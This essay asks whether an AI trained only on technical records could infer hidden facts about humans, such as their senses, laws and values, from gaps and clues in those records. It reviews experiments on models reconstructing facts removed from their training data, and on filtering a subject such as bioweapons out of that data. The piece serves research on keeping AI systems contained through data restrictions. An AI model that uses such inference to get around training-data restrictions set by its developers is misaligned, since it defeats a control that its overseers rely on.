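Nearly all screws have a right-handed thread, so turning them clockwise drives them in. The laws of mechanics are the same for a screw and its mirror image, so a left-handed thread would hold just as well. Workshops can make left-handed threads too, and the left pedal of a bicycle usually has one to stop it from working loose. If 100 workshops had each chosen at random, the chance of all of them choosing right-handed threads would be 0.5¹⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion billion billion. So something must have made the workshops choose alike.

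Most snail species have shells that coil to the right, and they inherit that direction from their ancestors without anyone designing it. A learner could suspect that screws similarly take their direction from earlier screws rather than from a designer's choice.

How changes spread would help separate the two explanations. A snail can't copy a useful feature from an unrelated animal, so new features mostly stay within a family. In engineering, a new alloy can appear in bicycles, aeroplanes and saucepans within a few years, though none of these descends from the others. A learner that found many such jumps would have good evidence that something was comparing designs and choosing among them.

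In practice, a strong learner would hardly need indirect negative evidence. Technical standards contain instructions meant for a reader, and program code contains names and comments that have no effect on the computer. Even if developers removed all the comments, the learner could easily infer from what remained that there were designers, mostly without reasoning from absence.

Shah worried that a STEM AI would have a reason to learn about the outside world and could then do so quickly, even if it didn't already understand human psychology. If it knew that designers exist, it would know what to look for.

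### What their bodies can do

Sound recordings leave out much of what a microphone could capture. A digital recording can only contain frequencies up to half the number of samples it takes each second. A CD has 44,100 samples per second, so it can't contain frequencies above 22,050 hertz (vibrations per second). Other equipment has very different limits.

| Equipment | Approximate highest frequency, in hertz |
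|---|---|
| Traditional telephone line | 3,400 |
| FM radio | 15,000 |
| CD | 22,050 |
| Music file with 96,000 samples per second | 48,000 |
| Medical ultrasound scanner | several million |

Young people can hear up to about 20,000 hertz, but a learner that knew nothing about ears would have to consider other reasons for the limit on a CD. Inability is a poor explanation, because the scanner shows that engineers can work with much higher frequencies. Cost is a better one, because doubling the range of frequencies doubles the size of an uncompressed recording. But storage has become thousands of times cheaper since the first CDs, and most music files still stop at about the same frequency. If cost were the main reason, the limit should have risen much further.

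The learner would also have to explain the other entries in the table. Telephone companies saved money by carrying only the frequencies needed for speech, and some music buyers pay for frequencies they can't hear. A learner that looked only at telephones would put the limit of human hearing at about a sixth of its true value.

Even if the learner found the right number, it might misunderstand what the limit means. It might conclude, for example, that higher sounds hurt listeners. Records of other machines could help correct this mistake. Engineers commonly run ultrasonic cleaning baths at about 40,000 hertz in rooms where people work, while they fit silencers to engines, which make much lower sounds. This would be strange if high frequencies were the painful ones, but it makes sense if people can't hear them.

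Screens contain a similar clue about eyes. Most have red, green and blue lights but no yellow one, and they show yellow by mixing red and green. An instrument that measures wavelengths can easily tell this mixture from pure yellow light. The eye can't, because it has three kinds of colour sensor and registers only how strongly each one responds. For each kind of sensor *i*, the response to the screen is:

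response of sensor *i* = *r* × *R*ᵢ + *g* × *G*ᵢ + *b* × *B*ᵢ

Here *r*, *g* and *b* are the brightnesses of the three lights, and *R*ᵢ, *G*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ are how strongly sensor *i* responds to each light at full brightness. To imitate yellow, the screen has to cause the same three sensor responses as real yellow light. That gives three equations with three unknowns, and the screen can usually produce the solution. For some very pure colours, the solution includes a negative brightness, so the screen can't show them. If the viewer had a fourth kind of sensor, there would be a fourth equation, and three lights would generally not be enough.

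The missing yellow light is therefore evidence that viewers have no more than three kinds of colour sensor. The main rival explanation is again cost, since viewers might have more kinds of sensor and three lights might be a cheap compromise. But engineers do use more than three bands of wavelengths when they need to, and satellites that photograph crops often record ten or more. If viewers had a fourth kind of sensor, film studios would probably pay for screens with a fourth light, but makers of expensive screens have mostly worked on making the three existing lights purer.

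Gaps in technical records seem quite informative about human bodies because many unrelated products have to suit the same ears, eyes and hands. But to interpret the gaps, the learner must know that screens are for looking at, and it may find direct statements about bodies first. For example, programs that make MP3 files shrink a recording to about a tenth of its size, partly by dropping sounds that louder ones would drown out. Their code contains a model of human hearing to do this, so a developer who wanted to hide the limits of hearing would have to remove that model too.

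### What their laws require

Wi-Fi routers in Europe can use 13 channels in one of the main frequency bands, while routers sold in the United States normally use only the first 11. The hardware is often identical, so the physics of radio and the price of parts can't explain the missing two.

American manufacturers might be copying one another, or a rule might be keeping them off those channels. If the same company's routers change at the border, copying becomes less likely, and if every company changed on the same day, a rule would be the best explanation. The learner could also notice that plugs, mobile phone frequencies and car headlights often change at the same borders, which suggests that something with a fixed territory makes rules about all of them. The learner could infer from this that governments exist, without having read a law.

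A strong learner would probably still get the rule wrong. The United States allows Wi-Fi channels 12 and 13 but strictly limits stray signals at the frequencies just above them, so manufacturers skip both channels to stay safely within those limits. A learner could mistake this margin for the rule, as it could with the lorry drivers who keep 50 metres from a wall.

### What they want

Tables of poisons often give the dose that kills half of a group of rats. Any doses they list for people come from accidents, suicides and murders, not from a similar experiment. Yet the tables are meant to protect people, and an experiment on people would measure the danger to them more directly than one on rats.

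A learner could rule out some explanations for why the records include an experiment on animals but never the same one on people. Drug companies pay volunteers to take small doses of new medicines, so people are available for experiments and researchers know how to run them. The figures from accidents show that researchers consider human data useful. Someone must also have thought of the experiment, since it differs from the animal version only in its subject.

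The remaining explanations for the absence of lethal experiments are the law, fear of punishment, and concern for the people who would die. These are hard to separate because people usually pass laws to protect what they care about. Records from places without such laws would help. But some wartime governments did carry out lethal experiments on prisoners, so the learner couldn't explain their absence elsewhere by a concern that everybody shares.

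Still, it would have learned the important fact that most researchers treat a human death as much worse than the death of a rat, though not why they do. People may object to the death itself or to the lack of consent, or researchers may just be protecting their own species. These explanations have the same implications for poisons but different ones for other cases, such as a dangerous experiment with a willing volunteer.

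Lifts are a less serious example of a rule that appears without its reason. In many American buildings, the buttons go from 12 to 14. The building plans show a thirteenth floor, so only the number is missing. In parts of East Asia, the missing number is often 4. A learner could work out that people avoid certain numbers and that the numbers vary by region. But it couldn't tell whether residents fear the number 13 or developers merely expect buyers to fear it. The usual explanation for avoiding 4 is that it sounds like the word for "death" in Chinese, and a lift's plans don't contain that information.

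### What could go wrong

A learner can use physics to work out that a design would work, but nearly all workable designs are missing from any record. If a machine has 20 parts and each part could take ten forms, there are 10²⁰ possible machines. If engineers had built a billion of them, the records would still cover only one in a hundred billion. So the absence of one particular machine is no evidence of anything. The learner has to find whole classes of design that engineers avoid, such as staircases with high steps, and then estimate how often somebody had a reason to build one, which a list of finished designs doesn't show.

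The learner also has to guess what engineers were trying to achieve, whereas the learner in the commuter example knew the goal. If no van in a company's logs goes faster than 90 km/h, the company may forbid higher speeds, or it may want to save fuel.

Habit can also look like a preference. A learner that assumed the chemists had chosen their usual amines carefully would have inferred advantages the amines lacked, or a preference the chemists may not have had. The same could happen with keyboard layouts. Most people type on the layout they learned first, so their use of it is weak evidence of what they would choose if they could start again.

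The hardest problem for a learner without human data may be thinking of the right explanations. We can easily guess why a lift has no button for 13 because we know about superstition. A system trained only on physics would have to come up with the idea of a being that avoids a number for no practical reason, and then judge that idea more plausible than an error in the plans.

A very strong learner might work out human limits and wishes from technical records alone. It could imagine many kinds of beings, work out what records each would leave, and keep the beings whose records match the real ones. If its records included biology, it could start from what is known about the ears, eyes and behaviour of other animals. But many different minds would design the same lift buttons, so even perfect reasoning could leave it with many possible beings.

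### Connecting scattered hints

Experiments on language models have tested parts of this ability. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) examined whether a model could work out a fact that no single document in its training data stated. The concern was that a developer might remove a dangerous fact from the training text but leave enough hints elsewhere for the model to reconstruct it.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and five places with names like "City 50337". The model received about 5,000 examples for each place. One distance puts a place on a circle around a known city, and a few such circles are enough to locate it. The researchers used only cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and made the distances slightly inaccurate, so that the model couldn't match them with memorised figures.

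The researchers then asked the model what country City 50337 was in and what people there commonly ate. The fine-tuning data didn't answer these questions, and the model wasn't allowed to reason in writing first. It still did consistently better than the baseline, and could say that City 50337 was Paris. In other experiments, models learned from individual coin flips that a coin was biased, or worked out a mathematical function from examples of its results. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. But the ability was unreliable, and GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions.

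This is good evidence that removing every direct statement of a fact may not be enough to hide it. But every example contained a positive hint, so it isn't evidence that models can learn from gaps. To test that, the researchers could have used a table of distances between the world's largest cities with Paris left out, and asked the model which city was missing. The experiment also relied on the model already knowing where Paris was. A system trained only on technical records would have no comparable knowledge of human life to help it interpret the hints.

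In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) studied the next step, inferring the best explanation for an observation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on 300 questions and answers about three invented chatbots. Pangolin always replied in German, Albatross answered only "yes" or "no" and was always wrong, and Axolotl used words that began with vowels. The training data described these habits but contained no examples of them. They then showed the models some typical replies, presented as the models' own, and asked the models for their name.

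GPT-4o could often identify itself as Pangolin after seeing German replies. In other cases the models had trouble identifying the names, though they were better at describing the behaviour. Seeing words that began with vowels even made GPT-4o less likely to call itself Axolotl. The difference may arise because Axolotl's replies are unusual only in the near absence of words beginning with consonants. A word like "apple" is common in ordinary English, whereas every German word is a sign of Pangolin. There are other possible explanations, and the experiment wasn't designed to separate them.

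In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in stages on replies with more and more words that began with vowels. A model already trained on text about Axolotl picked up the pattern more strongly than one that wasn't. So earlier training can affect what a model learns from later examples, even when no document connects the two.

### Removing a subject from the training data

Developers can also remove a whole subject from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons and trained models of just under 7 billion parameters on the rest. The models had much less knowledge of the subject and were resistant to later training on it, although they could still use the information when a prompt supplied it. At that size, at least, the models didn't reconstruct much of the missing information from the remaining text.

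That result is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep a model ignorant, but it may not carry over to human limits. Detailed knowledge of how to grow a virus is concentrated in a small part of the literature, where a filter can find it. The limits of human hands and ears affect the design of almost every tool, so a filter that removed every trace of them would leave very little engineering. The tests also measured only what the models knew about biology, not whether they could tell that someone had removed a subject, or guess who and why.

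None of these experiments tests what a model can infer about people from the gaps in technical records alone. A direct test could use simulated engineers whose limits the researchers know. In one simulated world, users might be unable to hear sounds above a certain frequency. In another, they might hear those sounds but find them painful, and in a third, the parts needed to produce the sounds might be too expensive. After the engineers in each world had designed thousands of products, the researchers would remove every document that mentioned users or prices and train a separate model from scratch on each world's remaining records.

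If the models could only detect that high frequencies were missing, they would not have identified the cause. To show that they had, they would have to predict what happens in situations that the records don't cover. For example, when the parts become cheap, new products should use high frequencies only in the third world. If engineers need a machine that makes high-pitched noise, they should shield it only in the second world. The researchers could then add a few records at a time, such as the plans of a cleaning bath or a new price list, and measure how many each model needed before its predictions became reliable.
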